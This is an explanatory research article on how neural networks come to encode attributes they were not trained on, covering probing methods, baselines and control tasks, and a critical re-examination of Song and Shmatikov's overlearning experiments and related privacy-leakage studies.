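# When neural networks learn attributes beyond their task

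## What it means for a network to have learned an attribute

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a neural network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, without giving it any labels for race. They could still use the network's internal activations to predict the race of the person in a new photograph with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

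Saying that a gender classifier "learned race" combines several claims that need different evidence. Information about race may already have been in the pixels, training may have made it more distinct, and the network's gender predictions may or may not depend on it.

### Networks, labels and attributes

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a non-linear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the vector of these activations for an input $x$ is the network's *representation* of $x$ at that layer.

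Song and Shmatikov split a model into two parts, written $M = C \circ E$. The encoder $E$ maps the input to a representation $z = E(x)$, and the classifier $C$ maps $z$ to a prediction. The split can come after any layer, but people often put it just before the last one, so that $C$ is a single layer and $E$ is everything else. Since $C$ receives only $z$, information missing from $z$ cannot affect the prediction, but $z$ may well contain a lot of information that $C$ does not use.

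The network is trained to predict the *target label*, written $y$. Its weights start out random. For each batch of training examples, a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the true labels. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

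An *attribute*, written $s$, is any other property of the input that someone could label. For the gender classifier, race, age, hair colour and background brightness are all attributes. None of them appears in the loss, so two networks that predict $y$ equally well can have the same loss even if one's representation reveals $s$ completely and the other's hides it. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether a representation reveals $s$, which also depends on the data, the architecture and the path gradient descent takes.

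### Reading an attribute with a probe

To find out whether a representation carries an attribute, researchers train a second, much smaller classifier on it, called a *probe*. They freeze the network's weights, run inputs with known values of $s$ through it, and record each input's representation at the layer of interest. They then train the probe to predict the attribute value from the representation and score it by its accuracy on held-out examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which can only take weighted sums of the activations and compare them. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. The same method works for any attribute with labelled examples.

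A probe's accuracy means little on its own, because it depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. An attribute is *decodable* when a probe predicts it more accurately than a stated baseline, so what the result shows depends on the choice of baseline.

The easiest baseline to beat is the majority guess, which always guesses the attribute's most common value. The *label-only baseline* is the best accuracy achievable by guessing the attribute from the target label alone. The *untrained baseline* is the accuracy of the same probe on the same network with its random starting weights.

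An example shows why the majority guess is not enough. Half of the inputs have $y=1$ and half have $y=0$. Attribute $A$ holds for 80% of the inputs with $y=1$ and for 40% of those with $y=0$. Overall $A$ holds for 60% of the inputs, so the majority guess scores 60%. Someone who knows the label does better by guessing "$A$" when $y=1$, which is right 80% of the time, and "not $A$" when $y=0$, which is right 60% of the time:

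$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

Suppose a probe on the trained network predicts $A$ with 70% accuracy, ten points above the majority guess. A network that predicts $y$ well has made $y$ easy to read from its last layers, and a probe that picked up only $y$ would also score 70%. The score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about $A$ beyond what $y$ reveals. A score of 78% would show this, because $A$ can't be predicted that accurately from $y$ alone.

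The untrained baseline alone does not solve the problem. If the probe scored 62% before training and 70% after, training made $A$ more decodable, but the whole gain could still be due to $y$. The baseline catches a different mistake, which is crediting training with information that random weights had already passed along. This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes for parts of speech scored only 3 points lower on a text-processing network with random weights than on their best trained one.

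### Encoded, learned, used

With the baselines in hand, the three claims can have exact meanings.

An attribute is *encoded* at a layer if it is decodable there relative to a stated baseline. It is *learned* if the same probe decodes it more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call such an attribute *enhanced*, and call one that training made less decodable *suppressed*. An attribute is *used* if changing it inside the network, while changing as little else as possible, changes the output.

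Usage in the literature is often looser. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, take a successful linear probe as evidence that a model "has learned" a concept. By the definitions above, it is evidence only that a layer encodes the concept. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use the word "representation" more strictly. They follow a convention from neuroscience that reserves it for activity that is both reliably decodable and causally effective, so they would not count an unused attribute as represented.

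A network can encode an attribute without having learned it. For example, Hermann and Lampinen could decode a shape's colour perfectly from the upper layers of untrained image networks.

A hypothetical network that flags patients whose body temperature is far from normal in either direction could learn an attribute without using it. Its input also includes dozens of irrelevant readings, and its random starting weights mix everything together, so a probe on the untrained network can barely tell fever from chill. Training leaves the network with two hidden units. One unit's activation is proportional to how far the temperature is above normal, and the other's to how far it is below. The output unit adds the two activations and compares the sum with a threshold. Training therefore lets a probe tell fever from chill without error by checking which unit is active. But the network doesn't use this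 distinction, because swapping the two activations would change fever to chill in the representation without changing the sum or the output.

Setting both units to zero would have changed the output, because it removes the size of the deviation as well as its direction. An experimenter could have mistaken that change for evidence that the network uses the distinction between fever and chill.

The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones, either. A network trained to name colours surely uses colour, but if colour was perfectly decodable before training, training could not have made it more decodable.

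A clean swap is rarely possible in real networks, so researchers remove the attribute instead. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with grammatical properties in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the representations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT predicted words from what remained. A probe could identify coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, against 32% for the majority guess, and removing this property cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions only cut it to 90%, so most of the drop came from the particular directions removed. Removing information about where phrases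 start barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after, even though a probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for the majority guess.

So the final layer encodes where phrases start, but word prediction from that layer hardly depends on this information. However, removing it lowered accuracy by nearly a point when the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it is in training. The weak dependence at the final layer may also arise because earlier layers have already used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The 85% is compared with a majority guess, so it doesn't show whether training put the information there.

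To say that a network learned an attribute from a task, we also need to know what it encoded before training on that task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks told past from present 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and it did no better on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word vectors at random, the probe's accuracy fell to 63%. If they had compared the trained network only with a wholly random one, they would have attributed to the judging task information that came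 from the earlier training. When a network is built on top of another, the fair way to measure what it learned from the new task is to compare it with the network as it stood when that task began.

### Strong probes and failed probes

A probe is itself a learning system, and a powerful one can learn an attribute that the experimenter then credits to the network. If the representation preserves the whole input in some form, a large enough probe with enough data can learn to predict anything the input determines, and its accuracy then reflects what the probe learned rather than what the network did.

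Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure called *selectivity*, which compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every context. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can solve it only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

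On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The part-of-speech scores are almost equal, but the larger probe could memorise nearly all of the control task, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its part-of-speech score and lowered its control score to 80.6%.

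Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from an untrained baseline. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer stacked on ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy alone suggests that training the layer achieved almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang interpret this to mean that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained layer but had to find something closer to grammar in the trained one. Zhang and Bowman's experiment also supports this interpretation, because the random network fell far behind every trained one when the probes had only 1% of the labelled data, too little to memorise much.

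Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accept the need for controls but object that control tasks do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method appeared the least selective of those compared by this measure and the most selective by another, and questions whether random labels guarantee that the representation doesn't help with the control task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the attribute values to someone who already has the representations, so memorising makes the message longer. These criticisms don't change the basic lesson, which is to ask how well the probe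 would have done on labels that the network had no reason to represent.

However, a control task is only useful if a probe could do well on it by memorising or taking some other shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on inputs it has not seen, and every probe looks selective. Hewitt and Liang's version works because words recur between the probe's training and test data, so a probe can do better by memorising their labels. Outside language, the experimenter has to identify the shortcut a probe could take and randomise the labels in a way that keeps that shortcut usable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that could score well just by detecting a state's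 position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps predict the label. The same method works in the example above. If $A$ is shuffled among inputs that share the same $y$, a probe trained on the shuffled values can reach 70% at best.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned an attribute, because the probe may be too simple. Suppose an attribute holds when exactly one of two on-off units is on. The two units together fully determine the attribute, but a linear probe can classify at most three of their four combinations correctly. The probe may also be applied to the wrong layer. Konz and colleagues found that a visual pattern, the boundary between finely and coarsely textured regions, was most decodable in the middle layers of an image network and much less so in the last ones.

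A learned attribute may also account for little of the variance in a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that outputs two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and gets both right on new data. In the activations just before the output, the easy feature accounts for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A linear probe with plenty of examples should still find the hard feature, since the network's own last layer does, but an analysis that keeps only the directions of greatest variance could miss it. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, where the hidden values determine the result but look like noise to anyone without the key. There is no sign that ordinary training produces anything like this, but the example shows that an attribute can't, in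 general, be assumed absent because no probe found it.

### Unintended attributes and where they come from

Here, an attribute is *unintended* if it is absent from the training objective, whether or not anyone minds. A network that sorts cats by breed and also encodes whether the photograph was taken indoors has learned an unintended attribute, though probably nobody cares. If the developers had added race to the loss as a second label, race would be intended, however objectionable. Song and Shmatikov's term, *overlearning*, is narrower. It covers only attributes that are sensitive for reasons of privacy or bias, and excludes any that correlate with the label or are merely finer or coarser versions of it. The mechanisms that produce unintended attributes don't depend on what people find sensitive, so the wider sense is better for asking why such attributes appear.

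A network's information about an attribute has four possible sources. It may persist from the input through the layers without any help from training. Features that the network builds to predict the label may also happen to serve for the attribute, as the two temperature units did. The attribute may correlate with the label in the training data, so that representing it lowers the loss. Or gradient descent may strengthen the network's response to the attribute as a side effect of how non-linear units learn, even though the attribute is uncorrelated with the label.

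## Overlearning: the original experiments and what they establish

Song and Shmatikov released their paper on overlearning in 2019 and changed the definition before publishing it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the first version, overlearning meant that a model implicitly learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are "statistically uncorrelated with the objective". In the published abstract, the attributes need only be "not part of the learning objective".

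The new condition is much weaker. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may also encode the breed. Breed is not part of the objective, but a beagle is always a dog, so breed is as strongly correlated with the label as an attribute can be. Only Song and Shmatikov's separate rule against finer and coarser versions of the label excludes such cases. Earlier work had already found that networks trained on coarse classes learn to tell the subclasses apart, and Song and Shmatikov wanted to show something less expected. Yet at least two of their seven datasets, and probably three, break this rule, and those three gave the most striking results.

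### The seven datasets

The experiments imitate an attack on a privacy measure called model partitioning. A phone runs the encoder $E$ on a photograph or a message and sends only the representation $z$, not the input, to a server, which runs the classifier $C$. But an attacker who can run the encoder on other, labelled inputs can train a probe and apply it to an intercepted $z$.

Song and Shmatikov trained each network on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest. The attacker's labelled set was half the size of the training set. The probe was a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and its input was the trained network's last layer before the output.

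Most of the networks were small. The two gender classifiers, one for UTKFace (over 23,000 face images) and one for FaceScrub (74,000 photographs of 500 people), had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Then came two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. The second had 64 units, so the probe received 64 numbers per face. The Health network was smaller, with two hidden layers. Its input was a medical record reduced to 112 yes-or-no features, from which Song and Shmatikov had removed the patient's age. The Twitter and Yelp networks applied convolutional filters to text.

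Places365 (photographs of scenes) and PIPA (photographs from public Flickr albums) were harder. For these, Song and Shmatikov added new layers on top of the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older image network. The AlexNet layers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Dataset | Target label | Attribute | Accuracy on target | Majority guess for attribute | Probe accuracy on attribute |
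|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | age, in 9 bands | 84.33% | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| UTKFace | gender | race | 90.38% | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub | gender | identity (500 people) | 98.77% | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 | indoor or outdoor | scene type (365 types) | 91.41% | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Twitter | age of author | author (151 people) | 76.22% | 6.93% | 38.46% |
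| Yelp | review score, 1 to 5 | author (137 people) | 57.81% | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| PIPA | identity of a face | whether two faces come from the same photograph | 77.34% | 68.50% | 87.95% |

The probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common class on every dataset. Song and Shmatikov conclude that models overlearn even in their higher, task-specific layers. They also found that a gender classifier trained on faces of a single race encoded race almost as well as one trained on faces of several races. Attempts to remove the attributes during training often failed or lowered accuracy on the target task.

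One of the majority rates looks wrong. The Places365 subset has 200 images in each of 365 categories, so the majority guess should be right about 0.27% of the time, not 1.37%. Dividing a category's full 200 images by the 14,600 images in the test set alone gives 1.37%. If that is where the figure came from, the mistake makes the result look weaker than it is.

### Re-purposing a trained network

In a second experiment, Song and Shmatikov tested whether someone could convert a trained network to predict the attribute instead. They kept its convolutional layers (for Health, the first hidden layer), gave the later layers new random weights, and continued training on a set of new examples labelled with the attribute. This set was 2% to 10% the size of the original data. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same examples.

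The re-purposed FaceScrub network identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than the one trained from scratch. The smallest set of new data contained only two or three photographs per person. On Twitter the advantage was 13 points with the least data and 7 with the most, as one would expect if the old features were making up for missing examples. The advantage peaked lower on the other datasets, at 8.5 points on Yelp, 6.5 on PIPA, 4.7 on UTKFace and 4.4 on Places365.

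Health was the exception: three of its five differences were negative, and the other two were below half a point. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that predicting age from the records is simple enough to learn from the small set alone.

These figures are noisy. The advantage on FaceScrub went from 7.0 to 15.1 and back to 7.0 points as the new data grew from 2% to 4% to 6%, and on Yelp it fell from 8.5 to 0.3 points between 6% and 8%. The amount of data can't plausibly explain such jumps, so any single entry could be off by several points. That matters most for UTKFace because its five gains are small, ranging from 0.25 to 4.7 points. All five are positive, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if re-purposing made no difference and the runs were independent.

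Song and Shmatikov argue from this experiment that regulators should control how people apply a network rather than what it learns. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to disclose the purposes for which they collect personal data. But a trained network could later be made to predict other things, even after its owner has deleted the training data, and nobody can list them all.

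### Attributes that contain the label

In FaceScrub, every person has one gender label, so identity determines gender. In Places365, a scene type such as "kitchen" determines whether the scene is indoors. In the Twitter data, the age label describes the author, so each author presumably belongs to one age group. Identity, scene type and author are therefore finer versions of the gender, indoor/outdoor and age labels, just as breed is a finer version of species.

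Song and Shmatikov nevertheless report almost no correlation between label and attribute for these datasets. They measure it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when one completely determines the other. They report 0.044 for FaceScrub, 0.052 for Places365 and 0.134 for Twitter. The standard formula would give 1 for FaceScrub and Places365, and also for Twitter if each author has a single age group.

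For $n$ inputs, $r$ label classes and $c$ attribute values, the formula is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

The statistic $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts for each combination of label and attribute differ from what independence would predict. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of inputs with label $i$ and attribute value $j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the overall shares of that label and that value. Then

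$$\frac{\chi^2}{n}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{p_{ij}^2}{p_i\,q_j}-1$$

In FaceScrub, all the photographs of person $j$ have the same gender $i$. So $p_{ij}=q_j$ for that gender and zero for the other, and the person contributes $q_j/p_i$ to the sum. The shares $q_j$ of the people of each gender $i$ add up to $p_i$, so each gender contributes 1. The sum is therefore 2, and $\chi^2/n=2-1=1$. The divisor is the smaller of $r-1=1$ and $c-1=499$, so $V=1$.

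The reported values suggest that the error came from dividing by the larger of the two numbers, which gives $\sqrt{1/499}\approx 0.0448$ for FaceScrub and $\sqrt{1/364}\approx 0.0524$ for Places365, almost exactly the published figures. This explanation fits Twitter less well, since 151 authors in five age groups would give 0.163. If the same error affects the other datasets, their correlations are also higher than reported. Health would rise from 0.149 to 0.42, Yelp from 0.033 to 0.19, and UTKFace from 0.035 to about 0.07, so only UTKFace could still be called "uncorrelated".

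This matters because an attribute that determines the label is useful for predicting it. FaceScrub has about 150 photographs per person. If photographs of the same people appear in both the training and the test data, a network can get their gender right by recognising them. The same applies to a network that predicts age from tweets and has seen hundreds of tweets by each author. FaceScrub and Twitter are also the two datasets on which re-purposing helped most. In these cases, a network may encode identity because it uses identity to do its task.

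### How much the label alone could explain

Even an attribute that refines the label can show that a network encodes more than the label, if the attribute can be predicted more accurately from the network's representation than from the label alone. Song and Shmatikov do not report this label-only baseline, but their figures give an upper bound on it. The best guess from the label alone is the most common attribute value within each label class. Correct guesses in one class make up at most the share of all inputs that have the guessed value, which is at most the majority rate. With $k$ label classes, the label-only baseline is therefore at most $k$ times the majority rate.

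For FaceScrub, the ceiling is 2 × 1.42% = 2.84%, and the probe scored 33.65%. For Places365, the ceiling is 2.74%, and the probe scored 31.03%. The FaceScrub network therefore encodes far more about identity than gender alone would reveal, even though gender follows from identity.

The margin is narrower for Twitter. If the data has five age groups, the ceiling on the baseline is 34.65%, about four points below the probe's 38.46%, but with six groups it would be above the probe's score. The true baseline is probably much lower, because the ceiling assumes that every age group contains an author as prolific as the most prolific one overall.

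For UTKFace this ceiling is 85%, which is too high to be useful, but the weak correlation gives a lower one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, knowing the label can raise accuracy above the majority guess by at most half the correlation, $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. Even with the higher estimate of 0.07, that is 3.5 points, so gender alone can't predict race with more than about 46% accuracy. The probe scored 62%. On Yelp the same calculation gives a ceiling of 19% if the reported correlation is right and 35% if it contains the suspected slip. The probe scored 33% there, which is convincing only if the reported correlation is right.

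The Health result is the weakest. The probe scored 32.52%, just above the 32.00% ceiling on the label-only baseline. As with Twitter, the true baseline must be lower, because reaching the ceiling would require every patient in one large age band to have an index of zero and every patient in another to have an index above zero. But the label-only baseline also ignores the graded score that the network computes to predict whether the index is above zero. This score probably rises with age, so a probe that reads it could distinguish very old patients from middle-aged ones even when both have the same label. The network could then reveal age just by estimating risk well. A stricter comparison would train the same probe on the network's output score alone.

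PIPA needs separate treatment because its attribute belongs to a pair of faces. The network's task is to recognise people, and people who know each other appear in the same photographs. A probe that reads two identities from two representations could learn which people tend to appear together, without picking up anything else about the photographs. Faces from the same photograph also share its lighting and colours, which the representations might retain from the pixels even without training. The 87.95% result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

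### What the comparison with random weights leaves open

The results so far don't show that training made the attributes more decodable, because Song and Shmatikov report no untrained baseline. The missing baseline matters most for Places365 and PIPA, whose networks started with ImageNet layers. Features that distinguish a thousand kinds of object would surely help to distinguish a kitchen from a bathroom, even before training on the new task. The right baseline for these two is the network with its ImageNet layers in place and its new layers still random.

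The re-purposing experiment partly fills the gap, because the networks trained from scratch began with random weights. On FaceScrub and Twitter, the weights left by the original training were a clearly better starting point for the attribute than random ones. (On Places365 and PIPA, the advantage could come from ImageNet unless the comparison networks also had those layers.)

But a network can be a better starting point for learning an attribute without that attribute being easier to decode from it. Training on almost any task with faces might produce edge and texture detectors that speed up later learning, whether or not those detectors already distinguish one person from another. A more informative control would re-purpose a network trained on the same photographs with a different label.

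UTKFace is the clearest test of the claim that a network encodes an attribute unrelated to its task. Gender is a weak predictor of race, the network had no layers pretrained on ImageNet, and the probe's accuracy is well above what the gender label could explain. It is less clear whether the network learned race. Skin tone is visible in the pixels, and Hermann and Lampinen's experiments showed that untrained image networks can pass colour intact to their upper layers. Much of the probe's 62% accuracy may therefore have been possible before training, and the re-purposing gains are too small to rule this out.

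FaceScrub gives better evidence of learning, but its attribute determines the label. Yelp comes closest to giving such evidence without this problem, because a reviewer's identity doesn't determine the score and re-purposing helped at every size, though the gains vary too much to rely on.

These experiments don't test whether a network uses the attribute, because Song and Shmatikov never changed it inside a network. They write that models may "recognize and use protected attributes internally", but their evidence concerns only recognition.

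### Leaks through gradients and output scores

The idea of overlearning came out of earlier work on a different kind of leak. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied a setting in which several parties train one network without sharing their data. Each party computes how its batch of examples would change the weights and sends the others only this update, the gradient. A participant can compute gradients for batches with and without some attribute, train a classifier to tell them apart, and apply it to the other parties' updates.

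The attack worked on attributes that were nearly uncorrelated with the task. Melis and colleagues tried sixteen pairs of target and attribute on a set of 13,233 face images. The correlations were all between −0.12 and 0.16, and the attack's AUC was never below 0.91. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random batch with the attribute above a random batch without it, so 0.5 is chance.) For a gender classifier and the attribute "Black", the correlation was −0.005 and the AUC was 1.0.

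That perfect score is less impressive because each decision drew on 32 faces. Half of the batches contained only faces with the attribute, and the others contained none. In a harder test, where only half of the photographs in a batch showed the person in question, the attack's AUC was still above 0.8 for three of five people.

A more basic problem is that gradients can leak attributes that the network has not learned. If $h_l$ is the vector of activations entering a layer with weights $W_l$, and $h_{l+1}=W_l h_l$ is the result, then the gradient of the error $\mathcal{L}$ for one example is

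$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l+1}}\,h_l^{\top}$$

The activations appear directly in the product, and in the first layer they are the input itself, so the gradient may reveal race even when all the weights are random. In a text experiment, Melis and colleagues trained a network to predict the scores of health care reviews and could infer the reviewed doctor's specialty almost perfectly from its updates. The network stores a vector for each word, and an update changes only the vectors of words that occur in the batch. Words such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" could thus reveal that a doctor was an obstetrician even if the network did not represent medical specialties.

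Melis and colleagues also plotted the activations of a trained gender classifier in two dimensions. The lower layers grouped faces by race and the highest grouped them by gender, so they concluded that the lower layers had learned to separate races. Shmatikov and Song, in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, make the same argument from similar plots. They attribute the effect to spare capacity, noting that networks are large enough to memorise random labels. But neither paper plots the untrained network, whose lower layers might also group faces by skin tone. When several parties averaged their updates over longer stretches of training, Melis and colleagues' attack detected two people's photographs but missed two others'. They suggest that the attack fails when the network does not separate the relevant features internally.

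Later work on training data distinguishes memorising a feature from relying on it. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* examines features that correlate with the label only by accident of the training data. Training methods designed to reduce a network's reliance on such features succeeded, but the network still memorised them.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much irrelevant information remains in the output of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three such models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked whether the image contained, say, a blue sphere. Before answering, a model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image from the highest of these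 scores.

The probes could barely estimate the number of other objects from the top two scores, which belong to "yes" and "no". Their average error was 1.78 objects, against a baseline of 2.00. The error fell to between 1.17 and 1.27 with the top 66 to 82 scores, depending on the model, and to between 0.60 and 0.73 with the best hidden layer. In ordinary photographs, when the question was about some other object, the probes could not tell from the top two scores whether a person was in the picture, but they could with 73% to 84% accuracy from the larger set.

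The question itself may account for part of this. Questions about the generated scenes used the shortest description that would single out the object, so a long description suggests a crowded scene. A photograph that prompts a question about a tennis racket probably has a person in it. A probe that recovered only the question from the scores would then do better than the reported baselines.

Another difference from Song and Shmatikov's experiment makes this result less surprising. A gender classifier has one task, whereas a vision-language model may be asked any question, including how many objects there are. The experiment adds a measure of how much the leak depends on the part of the output an observer can see. Many commercial services reveal the top 20 scores. When Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probes to those, the error in counting objects was between 1.50 and 1.67, so most,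 but not all, of the information about the background was lost.

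## Attributes left over from the input and the starting weights

The simplest explanation of why Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier encodes race is that the information was already in the input, random weights passed it from layer to layer, and learning to predict gender did not remove it.

### Why random layers preserve attributes

A representation is a function of the input, $z=h(x)$. Any rule $g$ for predicting an attribute from $z$ is also a rule for predicting it from $x$, namely $g(h(x))$. So the best possible prediction from $z$ can't be more accurate than the best one from $x$, whatever the weights are. The same argument applies from each layer to the next, so no layer can add information about the input.

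A layer can, however, make information easier for a simple probe to use. Take the earlier example of an attribute that holds when exactly one of two on-off units, $a$ and $b$, is on. No linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can predict it, but

$$a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

equals 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise. One extra ReLU unit therefore makes the attribute linearly decodable. A random layer probably won't contain exactly this unit, but a wide one contains many units that switch on at different points, and a linear probe can combine them to similar effect.

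Random layers also preserve what was already linearly decodable. Suppose a layer has $m$ units, and unit $i$ has the activation $z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$, where the weights in $w_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If we multiply each activation by its own weight vector and average, we get roughly half the input back:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i\;\approx\;\frac{x}{2}$$

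This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=(a+|a|)/2$. The $|a|$ term averages to zero, since $w_i$ and $-w_i$ are equally likely, and the $a$ term averages to $x/2$. The left-hand side is a set of weighted sums of the activations, so a linear probe can compute it. A probe on a wide random layer can therefore approximately reconstruct the input, along with any attribute that was linearly decodable from it. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and a trained probe can usually find better weights.

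Depth makes the probe's job harder. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, their representations after a very wide random ReLU layer are at an angle $\theta'$, where

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two inputs at right angles end up 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. More similar inputs stay closer together than less similar ones, but all the differences shrink, so a probe needs more examples to detect them. Narrow layers make the differences even harder to detect, because a few weighted sums can't distinguish as many inputs.

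### Attributes in untrained image networks

Hermann and Lampinen measured what untrained networks pass on from their input, using artificial images in which they controlled every attribute. Each image in their Trifeature set showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Each image in their Navon set showed a large letter made of copies of a different, smaller letter. They treated the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture.

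They trained linear probes on the upper layers of AlexNet and of ResNet-50, a much deeper image network. Before training, colour was the easiest of the three Trifeature attributes to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. With the Navon images, a probe could identify the shape or the texture with over 60% accuracy on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% on ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing among the 23 letters.

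Colour's advantage makes sense because an image's average colour is a weighted sum of its pixel values and barely changes when the object moves. A shape covers different pixels in each position, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels identifies it.

Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, though it stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen had made each of these layers only 29 units wide for Trifeature and 95 for Navon. AlexNet's convolutional part normally ends in 9,216 numbers, so the narrowing alone could explain much of the drop. Hermann and Lampinen leave the effect of width as an open question.

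They also compared whole representations by calculating how different each network's activations were for every pair of images, then correlating these differences between networks. Pairs of untrained networks had an average correlation of 0.619. Training can't explain this agreement, so it must come from the images and the architecture.

Random layers can even make fairly complex attributes easy to read. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of other objects, all matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. Of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 responded significantly more to faces than to the other objects.

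Baek and colleagues did not correct their significance threshold of 0.001 for the number of units tested, so about 22 units could have passed by chance. But the selected units responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects, which chance would not explain. They responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, so they weren't just detecting an eye or a patch of skin. The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first layer to 0.58% in the fifth, which suggests that the selectivity depends on several rounds of mixing and thresholding.

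The number of these units hardly changed when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value. This test is weaker than it sounds, because in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each weighted sum), multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the activations. A unit that responds more to faces than to flowers still does after the rescaling.

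Untrained networks also contain units that respond most to a particular number of dots, as Kim, Jang and colleagues found in *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They trace this response pattern to earlier units whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number of dots increases. A later unit that adds a rising response to a falling one can respond most to a number in between.

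*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), an earlier conference abstract by the same group (Jang, Kim and colleagues), used "untrained" more loosely. Its network was a trained AlexNet with the weights shuffled, which keeps the mix of large and small weights that training produced. However, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports number-selective units in a network before any training. These units' preferred numbers were skewed towards the lowest and highest, and their responses were more variable than after training.

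Both groups searched thousands of random units for the few that happened to respond to an attribute. A probe does much the same when it learns which activations to weight heavily, so it can succeed even if nearly all the units are useless to it.

### What training removes

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one attribute, such as shape, while the others varied independently of it. Colour and texture therefore could not help to predict shape.

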